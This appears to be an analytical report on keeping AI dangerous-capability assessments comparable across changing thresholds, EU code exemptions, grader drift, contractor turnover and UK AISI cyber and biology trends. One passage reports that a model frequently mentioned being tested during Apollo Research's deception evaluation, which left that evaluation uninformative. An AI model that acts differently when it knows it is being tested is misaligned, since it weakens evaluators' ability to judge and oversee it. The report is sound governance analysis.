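OpenAI's baseline may also change when the company finishes rewriting its framework. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but much of it dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If the new baseline were the tools of 2025 instead of those of 2021, a newer model with the same capabilities as one rated High today might fall below that threshold. Someone who compared only the two ratings would conclude that the newer model was safer.

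### How the thresholds have changed

Verdicts on different models are easy to compare when the threshold definitions stay the same. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber risk and later could not rule out Critical for Astra. Because it used the same definitions for both, the verdicts support the conclusion that Astra is more dangerous, even if the individual tests changed.

The wording of Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also stayed the same between version 3.0 of the framework, in September 2025, and version 3.1, in April 2026. But in version 3.1 the company added a lower "tracked" level for biological and similar weapons, which covers harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that Google DeepMind had placed below the critical level in 2025 could be above or below the new level, and the company would have to reassess the model to find out.

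Anthropic changed its biological thresholds three times between March 2025 and May 2026, according to its dated list of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.1 added an upper threshold, CBRN-4, above the existing CBRN-3. The abbreviation refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy, and CB-1 and CB-2 replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. In May, version 3.3 changed the definition of CB-2.

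Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy in February was that no company can control the risk alone. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

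Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, warning that ruling out the upper biological threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" (quoted in Zhang). The new policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of tying each threshold to a fixed safety level. This lets assessors use better evidence as it appears, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment is. One developer's standards could differ as much between assessments made a year apart.

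The definition of CB-2 matters most for comparing recent models. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the threshold before May 2026 concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model now meets it only if it could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. In the current policy, such specialists number perhaps a few hundred, the team using the model has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

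Anthropic calls this a clarification, saying the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, but the new wording also changes the threshold against which models are compared. A model that lets an expert team finish its work in half the time without replacing the one specialist the team lacks could well have crossed the old threshold, but it does not cross the new one.

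The table sets out which of Anthropic's judgements still correspond.

| Earlier judgement | Later threshold | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3, help to people with basic technical training | CB-1 | Most findings on chemical and biological weapons, because the attacker is the same |
| CBRN-4, help to state programmes | CB-2 before May 2026 | Findings on expert teams, with some doubt because the description of the attacker changed |
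| CB-2 before May 2026 | CB-2 since May 2026 | A finding of "not reached" probably still holds |
| Radiological and nuclear parts of the CBRN levels | None | Nothing |
| Cyber category, without a threshold | None | There were no verdicts to carry over |

Verdicts may not be comparable even where the thresholds match. According to the online notes *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The safeguards it applied earlier to Opus 4.5 are weaker evidence of danger, because a developer can apply safeguards as a precaution.

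The third row of the table supports an inference in only one direction. A model that can replace a leading specialist would almost certainly substantially help an expert team, but the reverse does not follow. If Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold in February, it is probably below the new one too. But Anthropic's September finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 does not show that Opus 5.5 was below the old threshold. The two findings of "not reached", seven months apart, are therefore compatible with a model having crossed the old threshold in between, though they look like evidence that little had changed.

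Removing cybersecurity from Anthropic's policy caused less disruption than one might expect, because the company had never issued a verdict against a cyber threshold and still publishes cyber test results. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 2.2 described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold and the safeguards open. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite do not explain why it dropped this category and kept the biological ones. Outsiders can still follow the test scores, but no stated level of cyber ability commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards.

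### The EU's test for a "similarly safe" model

Whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one also has legal consequences in the European Union. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most capable models. It lets a developer claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already cleared, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this claim separately for each kind of risk, so a model could qualify for biology but not for cybersecurity.

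The developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. It then compares the new model with the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and ability in the risky field. The new model must not score higher on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that could make the new model materially more dangerous. Throughout, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it does not know about the reference model.

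A developer that makes this case can skip outside tests before release. After release, it does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model or the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. It still has to run its own tests, decide whether the risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

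The reference model must also meet conditions. Either it was on the market before the EU published the code in July 2025, or it has gone through the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report on it. The developer must know the model well (this is assumed if the developer built it) and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

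### Five negligible gains

The ratcheting described earlier could also get past the EU's test. Suppose a reference model scores 50% on a biological benchmark with 400 questions. Over the next two years, its developer releases five models that score 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60%. It compares each model with the one before, finds a gain of 2 points each time and calls it negligible. The last model is 10 points above the reference model, and no outside evaluator has tested any of the five.

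Testing each gain for statistical significance would not reveal this. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for each 2-point gain runs from about −5 to 9, so every step is compatible with no improvement. The interval for the total gain of 10 points runs from about 3 to 17, so only a comparison of the fifth model with the original would give clear evidence of an increase.

The code allows such a chain only if a model that qualified as similarly safe can itself become the next reference model. A developer could argue that it can, because the model went through the assessment that applied to it, its risks were acceptable and the AI Office has its report.

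The better reading is that a similarly safe model that skipped parts of the full assessment cannot serve as a reference model. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the code's provision for a reference model that loses its status refers to the parts that the similarly safe model had skipped. The code's rules are also meant to be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, and a chain of untested models would defeat that purpose. On this reading, the developer has to compare the fifth model with the original, and 10 points is not a negligible margin. But the conditions don't explicitly forbid a chain, so a developer could argue that one is allowed.

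Other rules would catch some chains even on the looser reading. For biological and cyber risks, developers must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and check every model against them. If the next level corresponded to 55% on this benchmark, the third model would reach it no matter how little it improved on the second, though this check works only until the benchmark saturates.

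The required safety margin helps too, if developers take it seriously. With 400 questions, a measured gain of 2 points could be a real gain of 9, so the developer should not treat it as negligible just because it could also be zero. Narrowing the uncertainty to 3 points either way would take about 2,100 questions for each model, or fewer if both models answered the same questions. Quick benchmarks are often much smaller than that. The code gives no figure for "negligible", so the developer must choose both the margin and the test.

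The exemption from six-monthly updates makes the problem worse, because regular updates require a developer to reassess the total risk, however small the latest step was. A developer that releases a chain of similarly safe models could avoid both the outside tests and the six-month deadline.

Google DeepMind has a clearer rule, which is to compare a new version with the last one that had a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, not with the last one released. In the example, it would measure gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and at some stage the gain would be large enough to require a new assessment. The company still decides when that is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique published on Substack, objects more generally that the framework depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

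OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release. Its examples of incremental updates that need assessment include only those with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, and it does not specify which earlier version is the baseline. Five small, expected gains might each fall outside that description. OpenAI's general rule would still require an assessment if an update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards did not address.

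The EU could close the gap by adding one sentence to the code, requiring that a reference model has had the full assessment, including the outside tests, and that developers measure every later gain from that model. Developers would then pay for a full assessment once every few releases instead of every time, and small gains would add up towards the next full assessment.

### Keeping a dated threat model

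Threat models and thresholds sometimes have to change, because attackers find new routes or a definition turns out to measure the wrong thing. A developer can keep its assessments comparable through these changes if it gives the threat model a version number, a date and a log of changes, as it would for software.

Each version would describe the attacker by attributes such as Zhang's. For a cyber attack, the Frontier Model Forum recommends also specifying the flaws the attacker exploits, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The developer should add the counterfactual baseline with its year, the wording of the threshold and the tests it uses as evidence. It should also record what result would change its conclusion. The EU code already requires part of this, since a developer's report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting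 the risk would no longer hold.

The code also requires developers to keep a change log, with a version number, a date and the reasons for each change, for both their general policy and their reports on individual models. Anthropic keeps a similar log and publishes marked-up copies of most of its smaller revisions. Readers can see from a log which words changed, but not whether the change affected any verdict.

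To find out, the developer can apply both the old and the new version for one release. Ideally, the same people would judge the new model and its predecessor under each version. An invented example, modelled on the change to CB-2, shows what this could reveal:

| | Old threat model | New threat model |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous model** | Not reached | Not reached |
| **New model** | Reached | Not reached |

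Without the overlap, the developer would publish only the top-left and bottom-right verdicts, and readers would see "not reached" twice. Publishing all four shows readers that the new model is more dangerous by the old standard and that the verdict stayed the same only because the developer revised the threshold. The developer may have good reasons for preferring the new standard, and it can explain them.

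The overlap takes little extra work if both versions rely on the same test results, because the assessors only have to write a second judgement. It takes more work when the counterfactual baseline changes, because an uplift trial would then need two comparison groups, one with the old tools and one with the new. A developer that cannot add the extra group to a full trial could add it to a short written exercise instead.

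Secrecy is not a serious obstacle either, because the developer can keep the detailed routes of attack confidential and still publish the version numbers, the dates, a general description of each change and the four verdicts.

During the overlap, the developer should apply the safeguards required by the stricter of the two verdicts. Otherwise, it could raise a threshold just as a model was about to cross it, then release the model without the promised safeguards. This rule will sometimes impose safeguards because of a mistaken definition, but only for one release. If a new kind of attack makes the old threat model dangerously lenient, the stricter new version applies at once, and recording the verdict under the old one as well does no harm.

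## What is lost when contractors or partners change?

Assessors know a good deal about a test that its instructions leave out. If different people take over the work, a developer can therefore keep the same test, threat model and threshold and still lose the ability to compare results between models. How much of this knowledge the developer loses depends on whether individuals leave a firm that continues the work, a new firm takes over the old test, or a new firm brings its own test.

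### What leaves with the assessors

Graders develop scoring standards that they never write down. Suppose a model has to explain why a yeast culture failed to grow, and the scoring guide says the answer must mention contamination. Some answers say only that the flask may have been dirty, and the graders agree to accept this. Unless somebody adds the ruling to the guide, a new grader may mark the same answer wrong.

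Assessors also learn a test's faults. Suppose 5 of 100 computing tasks crash whatever the model does, and the old team leaves them out of the score. A model that solves 57 of the other 95 scores 60%. A new team that doesn't know about the fault would count the crashes as failures and report 57% for the same model.

Skill at elicitation is harder to write down than either of these. A team can hand over its final prompts, but a new model may need different ones, and the people who found the old prompts by trial and error know which approaches were worth trying.

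The reasons for an earlier judgement can disappear too. A system card may record that the assessors found a score reassuring without mentioning that two of them disagreed, or that they distrusted a quarter of the tasks. The transcripts, which record what a model or a trial participant wrote, can also be lost, and without them nobody can score the old work again.

| | New people, same firm | New firm, old test | New firm, its own test |
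|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten scoring standards | Colleagues can pass them on | Lost unless the old graders explain them | The new firm has its own |
| Knowledge of past failures | Partly kept | Lost unless written down | Lost, though much of it concerned the old test |
| Elicitation skill | Depends on who left | Prompts may transfer, experience does not | The new firm has its own |
| Reasons for earlier judgements | Kept if colleagues took part or wrote them down | Kept only if the developer has a record | Kept only if the developer has a record |
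| Old transcripts | Kept | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Outsiders are most likely to miss a change when a new firm takes over the old test, because the test has the same name in both system cards. When the new firm brings its own test, the change is obvious, and the developer knows it has to link the two tests before comparing scores. Staff changes inside a firm can be just as hard to see. If the three people who ran a test all leave, the system card still names the same firm, even though that firm may know little more about the test than a competitor would.

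### Strict and generous graders

Some graders are stricter than others, whatever the quality of the work. Suppose an old panel gave an old model's answers an average of 60 out of 100, and a new panel gives the new model's answers 70. This looks like a gain of 10 points. But when the new panel scores the old model's stored answers, it gives them 66. The gain is therefore 4 points, and the other 6 come from the change of panel:

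70 − 60 = (70 − 66) + (66 − 60) = 4 + 6

The new score for the old model can also affect an earlier verdict. If the test threshold was 65, one panel scored the old model below it and the other scored it above. The assessors would then need to work out which panel's standard fits the threshold better, as well as correcting the comparison.

School testing organisations routinely make this check, which they call trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how graders on a second occasion rescore a selection of answers from the first. The testers then look for drift, a change towards stricter or more lenient scoring.

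The number of stored answers needed depends on how much the panels' disagreement varies from one answer to the next. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the average difference extends 1.96 × 12 / √n points either way, where n is the number of answers:

| Stored answers rescored | 95% interval for the difference between panels |
|---|---|
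| 10 | ±7.4 points |
| 35 | ±4.0 points |
| 62 | ±3.0 points |
| 140 | ±2.0 points |
| 550 | ±1.0 point |

The 12 points are an assumption, which a team could replace with its own figure after rescoring about 30 answers. With 140 answers, the estimate that the new panel is 6 points more generous would have an interval from 4 to 8. With 10 answers, the interval would run from about −1 to 13, so the assessors could not tell whether the new panel was more generous. An uplift trial with small groups may leave only 10 written protocols from people who used the old model. Rescoring them is still worthwhile, but it would reveal only a large difference between the panels.

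The choice of answers matters as well as their number. According to Donoghue and Sgammato, testers can take equal numbers from each score level, match the original spread of scores or combine the two methods. Taking equal numbers ensures that the sample includes rare scores, but it can distort the average. Suppose the old panel rated 80% of the answers good and 20% poor, and the new panel agrees about the good ones but gives the poor ones 10 points more. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the new panel looks 5 points more generous. Weighting the results by the original shares gives the correct difference of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

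The usual statistics can also be wrong when testers choose which answers to rescore by their old scores. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, point out that testers commonly analyse rescored answers with procedures that assume an incorrect sampling model. Choosing answers by old score fixes the mix of old scores in advance, so only the new scores are a matter of chance. It can also mislead AI assessors who rescore only the worst answers. Some of those answers got low scores because the first grader was harsh that day, so a second panel will tend to score them higher even if it is no more generous overall. A random sample avoids both problems.

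The graders should not know which model wrote an answer, what score it got before or what result the developer hopes for. Someone outside the panel should remove model names, dates and old marks, put all the answers in the same format, and mix old and new ones in random order. Mixing also means that if graders become stricter as they get tired, both models' answers are affected equally. If several graders share the work, each should grade answers from both models.

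Graders may still recognise newer models by their style. To check for this, the graders can guess which model wrote each answer after they finish scoring. If the batch contains equal numbers of answers from two models and the graders are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, they could have favoured the newer model without meaning to.

A grading program needs the same check when it changes, particularly if it relies on an AI model that its developer may update or withdraw. Rescoring takes much less work in this case, and the program can usually rescore every stored answer instead of a sample.

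### How much graders drift in school tests

Graders of large school tests can be very consistent over time. In TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, graders rescore answers from the previous round. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports an international average of 97% exact agreement between old and new scores in fourth-grade mathematics. On one-point questions, 97% agreement means the average score can shift by at most 3 percentage points, which would happen only if every disagreement went the same way.

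An average can hide poor agreement on particular questions, however. In fourth-grade science in 2011, graders in Italy matched the old scores 91% of the time on average but only 49% on their worst question, according to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2011 Trend Scoring Reliability for the Fourth Grade Constructed-response Science Items*. One such question has little effect on a test with hundreds of questions, but it could change the conclusion of an AI assessment with six tasks.

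Drift also seems small over longer periods. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a study published in 2019 of one large testing programme. Graders became slightly stricter over time on some aspects of essay writing and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on pupils' final scores was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. sells scoring services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although the study appeared in an academic journal.

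These results come from grading short answers with detailed guides and many graders. They probably understate the drift in AI assessments, where a few specialists may judge a long plan for its feasibility or originality. Those specialists have fewer fixed rules to follow, and with so few of them, one unusual grader has more influence on the average.

### When the new firm also runs the model

Rescoring stored answers corrects for the new graders only. In the example above, the gain was 4 points on the assumption that the same team had drawn out both models' answers. If a new firm ran the new model, its prompts and tools may have been better or worse than the old firm's. The stored answers cannot show this, because the old firm produced them. The new firm has to run the old model itself:

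| Model | Who ran it | Who graded it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old firm | Old panel | 60 |
| Old | Old firm | New panel | 66 |
| Old | New firm | New panel | 61 |
| New | New firm | New panel | 70 |

The new firm got 5 points less out of the old model than the old firm did. If its weaker elicitation lowered the new model's score by the same amount, the real gain is 70 − 61, or 9 points. The uncorrected gain of 10 was nearly right only because generous grading and weak elicitation almost cancelled out. A developer that corrected for the graders alone would have reported a gain of 4 points and underestimated the new model.

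This full check is not available for every kind of test. In expert red teaming, a new panel can rescore the old conversations, but it cannot tell what the old specialists would have asked the new model. Specialists who ask easier questions will find less danger, however fairly they judge the answers. Similarly, rescoring the old protocols from an uplift trial does not correct for a change in participants and supervisors. In both cases, the new firm would have to test both the old and the new model side by side.

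### Turnover in shipyards, ambulances and shops

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple analysed shipbuilding in the United States during the Second World War. Workers normally get faster as they build more ships. They found that the knowledge gained this way depreciated rapidly, so a yard's total past output overstated how much knowledge it retained. Yards that started later were more productive than earlier ones, apparently because they could use what others had learned, but they no longer seemed to benefit from learning elsewhere once they were in production.

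In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) returned to the original records in the National Archives and accounted for changes in the kinds of ship that the yards built. He found that forgetting was much slower than economists had reported, and possibly zero. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will slow down even if its workers remember everything. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces its contractor and its test at the same time cannot tell which of the two caused a change in the results.

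Another study suggests that it matters who leaves. In work described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?*, economists examined the cost of building two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and then quickly returned to normal. The assembly workers had been away, but supervisors and managers stayed and kept their knowledge of the process. For an AI assessment, this suggests keeping the person who designed the test even if most of the graders change.

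None of these studies could follow individual workers. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could, because they had records of ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi that identified the paramedic. They measured performance by the time from the call until the patient reached hospital, which averaged 36 minutes, and their main analysis covered 139,651 calls from 2001 to 2005. Their model gives every paramedic a stock of experience, which loses some of its value to the firm each quarter:

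value next quarter = λ × value now, if the paramedic stays

value next quarter = γ × value now, if the paramedic leaves

David and Brachet estimated λ at 0.77 and γ at 0.37. The firm therefore loses 23 of every 100 units of a paramedic's experience in a quarter because skills fade, and another 40 if the paramedic leaves. After allowing for the experience replacements gain, they attributed about 62% of the forgetting to turnover.

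They also found that rates of hiring and leaving had almost no relation to performance once they compared each area with itself over time. A firm that loses a veteran has the same turnover rate as one that loses a recent recruit, but it loses far more experience. So if two of an AI assessment's ten assessors left, knowing that they had written the scoring guide would be much more useful than knowing how many had left.

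The 62% figure should not be applied to AI assessors. A paramedic repeats similar tasks under time pressure, handling about 18 injury calls a quarter, whereas an assessor may work on only a few models a year. David and Brachet cite evidence that speed fades faster than accuracy, and accuracy matters more in an assessment. But a paramedic who joins a new firm arrives with standard national training. AI assessors have no equivalent, so a replacement may need to learn more from predecessors.

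Written procedures appear to reduce the damage from turnover. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analysed 48 months of turnover in the American shops of a large retail chain. On average, shops with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced where managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but did not appear where managers enforced them. Managers who enforced the procedures may also have been better in other ways, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

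*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) used data from 30 divisions of one public agency. For highly standardised tasks, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. This suggests that some new staff may be useful, but that procedures can't fully protect even a well-documented task if too many people leave.

Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that repeats known tasks, so the retail result applies best to question sets with fixed prompts and a clear scoring guide. It applies poorly to expert red teaming, where the assessor is supposed to try things nobody has written down. A developer therefore becomes more vulnerable to losing particular people when it relies more on red teaming and human trials, as Anthropic did when its automated tests stopped being informative.

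No published study appears to have measured how a change of assessors affects findings about AI risk. A study could do this by having an experienced team and a new team assess the same model separately, with the same test and the same amount of time. Until then, evidence from other work can show which kinds of loss to look for, but not how many points they change a model's score by.

### Changes and interruptions among AI assessors

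A contractor's name can change while much of its knowledge remains. Gryphon Scientific, a small biosecurity consultancy, worked on biological risk tests for OpenAI and Anthropic before Deloitte acquired its business in 2024. Deloitte later designed Anthropic's virology protocol trials, possibly with former Gryphon specialists. Expertise may also be lost while a contract continues, if the specialists leave soon after an acquisition. A system card would be more informative if it recorded how many of the people who designed, ran and graded a test had worked on the previous one.

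Partners can also take part without reaching a result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment of it. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. The case concerns deception, not biological or cyber risk, but the same could happen in either field. A missing result of this kind leaves a gap in the series and is not evidence that the model is safe or dangerous. The developer should state the reason for the gap, as Anthropic did here, so that readers can distinguish a partner that found nothing from one that ran out of time or was never asked.

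Tests can stop for reasons unrelated to the partner's skill. In July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. A halt like this affects comparisons even if every contractor later returns, because a model assessed in the meantime lacks results that its predecessor had. The developer may be tempted to fill the gap with internal tests. Even if these are good, an internal score for one model and an external score for the next differ in graders, prompts and tools. Once testing resumes, the contractor can close the gap by testing the model that was missed, if the developer has kept the exact version.

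Interruptions matter more when developers share a contractor. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, has run cyber tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a shared contractor lost its leading specialists or suspended its work, several companies could lose comparable results at the same time. If its graders became 6 points more generous, every client's next model would score 6 points higher for that reason alone, and outsiders could mistake the change for an industry-wide jump in capabilities.

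Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because a contractor that uses the same graders and set-up for two companies can compare their models better than the companies can. Giving every developer its own contractor would lose that advantage. Instead, the shared firm could regularly rescore a fixed set of old transcripts, and a second firm could learn the test well enough to take over.

### Handing over the work

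The contract should specify who owns the test, the scoring guide and the transcripts, and what the next assessor may use, because a developer has little influence over a contractor that has already left.

If the developer owns everything, it can easily pass the material to the next contractor, but test questions could leak into its training data, and outsiders may doubt that the test was independent. If the contractor owns everything, it can keep the test secret more easily and use it for several companies, but the series of assessments may end with the contract. As a compromise, the contractor could keep the test and deposit an encrypted copy with a public institute. The next assessor could use the copy to compare old and new models but would not be allowed to sell the test elsewhere. An institute is also a better place than an ordinary company archive to store transcripts that contain dangerous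 biological details.

The EU's code of practice covers part of this problem for the developers that sign it. Under the European Commission's text, they must give both in-house and independent evaluation teams test sets and past results "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. A new contractor can therefore cite the code when asking what its predecessor found. However, the code does not mention scoring rulings or abandoned prompts, and a developer can dispute what is appropriate.

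Outside evaluators' transcripts are harder to pass on. The code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission, because a developer that studied them might prepare its next model for the tests. But this also means the contractor may have the only copy. If the contractor closes or deletes its files, the new panel will have nothing to rescore. Evaluators could agree in advance to let a third party store the transcripts, which would preserve them without showing them to the developer.

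The code also requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are far too few to compare two panels. If the standard deviation is 12 points, as assumed earlier, the interval would extend more than 10 points either way. The AI Office can ask for enough further samples to do a proper check, but it would have to ask while they still existed.

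Documents are less likely to be lost than transcripts. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, which is much longer than most contracts or jobs in the field are likely to last. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but the code states the ten-year period before it introduces this duty and sets no separate period for it, so the reasons for a judgement could be lost before the scores are. Developers also need not keep the decision records in one place. They may compile them when the AI Office asks, which could be difficult once the people who made the decisions have left.

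A useful decision record can be short. It would list which answers were hard to score and how the graders ruled on them, which tasks were faulty, which prompts failed, and who disagreed with the verdict and why. Assessors should write it during the assessment, because people who already know the verdict may remember their reasons as clearer than they were. When a developer later corrects a result, as Anthropic did with its virology score for Opus 4.5, the record can explain the change.

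Time is the other constraint. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a minimum that suits most risks and methods, and this has to cover adapting the test, fixing errors, running it and analysing the results. If three graders each rescored 140 stored answers at half an hour per answer, each would need 70 hours, or almost nine working days. A new contractor that started only when the new model arrived would therefore spend nearly half of the 20 days rescoring the previous model's answers.

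The new panel could rescore most of the old answers before the new model is ready. To still benefit from mixing old and new answers, it should hold back perhaps 40 of the 140 old answers and mix them with the new model's. If the panel scores these 40 as generously as it scored the first 100, within chance variation, its standards probably have not changed between the two rounds.

Ideally, the contracts also overlap for one release, so that both firms assess the new model. In the example with two panels, the new panel gave the old model's answers 66 and the new model's 70, a gain of 4 points. Suppose the old panel, which gave the old model's answers 60, is still available and gives the new model's 67, a gain of 7. If chance does not explain the difference between these gains, the panels value different things, and no single correction for severity can reconcile their scores. The panels can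 then look at the answers on which they disagree most. One panel might be rewarding practical detail and the other originality, and the scoring guide should have settled how to weigh them.

An overlap means paying two contractors for one release, and a firm that is losing the work may not assign its best people to the overlap. The developer can reduce the cost by having the old firm score only a sample and spend a few days with its successor. It should also write payment for this time into the original contract, when the firm still has a reason to agree. If a contractor leaves suddenly, an overlap is impossible, and the next assessor will have only the deposited test, transcripts and decision records.

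## Do standing teams and institutes keep a better record?

A permanent team that assessed every model could avoid these losses. The same people could grade old and new answers by the same standard. They would own the tests, so the series of assessments would not end when a contract did. They could store transcripts that a developer would hesitate to leave with a temporary contractor, and they could rerun an old model whenever a test changed. They would also have a good reason to keep careful records, because they would need them to assess the next model.

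The time it takes to build tests strengthens the argument for standing teams. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours on test suites that it meant to reuse as models became more powerful. A contractor hired for one release could not spread that work over later ones. AISI also argues that state evaluators can use national security information, which might show, for example, the step at which real groups have failed to make a weapon.

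A permanent organisation can still lose its staff, its tests, its access to new models, its funding or its freedom to publish, and it can lose any one of these while keeping the other four. The UK institute is the best place to check all five, because it has tested models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by December 2025.

### Biology and chemistry at the UK institute

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. To measure scientific knowledge, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience also answered them. Some are troubleshooting questions, in which the model has to explain why an experiment went wrong. In a separate test, the model is shown a picture, perhaps of a contaminated petri dish, with a question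 a novice might ask about it.

| Test | Experts' score | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 40% below experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above experts |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | First above experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
| Troubleshooting with pictures, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Far below experts until shortly before | First above experts in mid-2025 |

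The percentages in the last two columns are relative to the experts' scores. A model 60% above a baseline of 38% answers about 61% of the questions correctly, and one 90% above a baseline of 44% answers about 84% correctly. The troubleshooting questions will soon be too easy to separate new models from old ones. The relative figures also depend on which experts took part. If the biology panel had averaged 48%, the model that scored 61% would be only 27% above it. Using the same panel's score as the baseline for every model avoids this problem when comparing models, but it doesn't show whether the panel was typical.

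The biology results start with models from 2022, before the institute existed, so its staff must have tested those models after their release. This supports using standing teams, because a firm hired to assess one new model would seldom have time to test several old ones as well.

It is less clear how many of the questions have stayed the same. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported results on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. The two later sets contain at least 560 between them, so most of the questions may be the same, but similar totals don't prove it.

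The institute also had models write laboratory protocols. Two AI graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that it lacked an essential component. Staff then checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. This check is valuable over a long series of assessments because the graders' scoring can drift, and laboratory results don't depend on it. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

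The institute also ran the trial of written virus-recovery protocols mentioned in the first section. Its result was 4.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. That is good evidence that models helped, but a single trial can't show whether a later model helps more.

AISI does not intend its trends report to compare particular models or developers. Its charts plot the best result so far, so the line cannot fall even if a new model does worse than the last. Outsiders can see from the charts that the frontier advanced, but not how much a particular model improved on its predecessor.

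### Cyber tasks and the network range

The institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them. That year, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks typically need more than ten years' experience.

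AISI also measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to AISI, this length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. It borrowed the method from METR, but the task lengths are experts' estimates of how long a person would take, and other experts might have given different estimates.

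In May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The doubling time makes a large difference to yearly growth, since task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year if it doubled every eight months and eightfold if it doubled every four.

Some apparent acceleration can come from how the institute runs its tests. In the summer, AISI showed that raising the limit on a model's computing budget changes both how capable each model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move. Suppose a model manages 30-minute tasks on a small budget, and another released a year later manages 120-minute tasks on a large one. Task length seems to have doubled every six months. But if the older model manages 40-minute tasks on the large budget, the doubling time at that budget is about seven and a half months, so a doubling time is hard to interpret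 without knowing the budgets used.

Better tools have a similar effect. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that an unoptimised one needed. A new contractor who arrived with the better tools would not have known how much of the higher score came from them.

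Separate tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The institute tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete a long sequence of actions. The trends report describes one with nine hidden pieces of text, or flags, and gives results for the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. The institute measured each flag in isolation, which can make a full attack look closer than it is, because the chance of failing at some point grows over nine stages.

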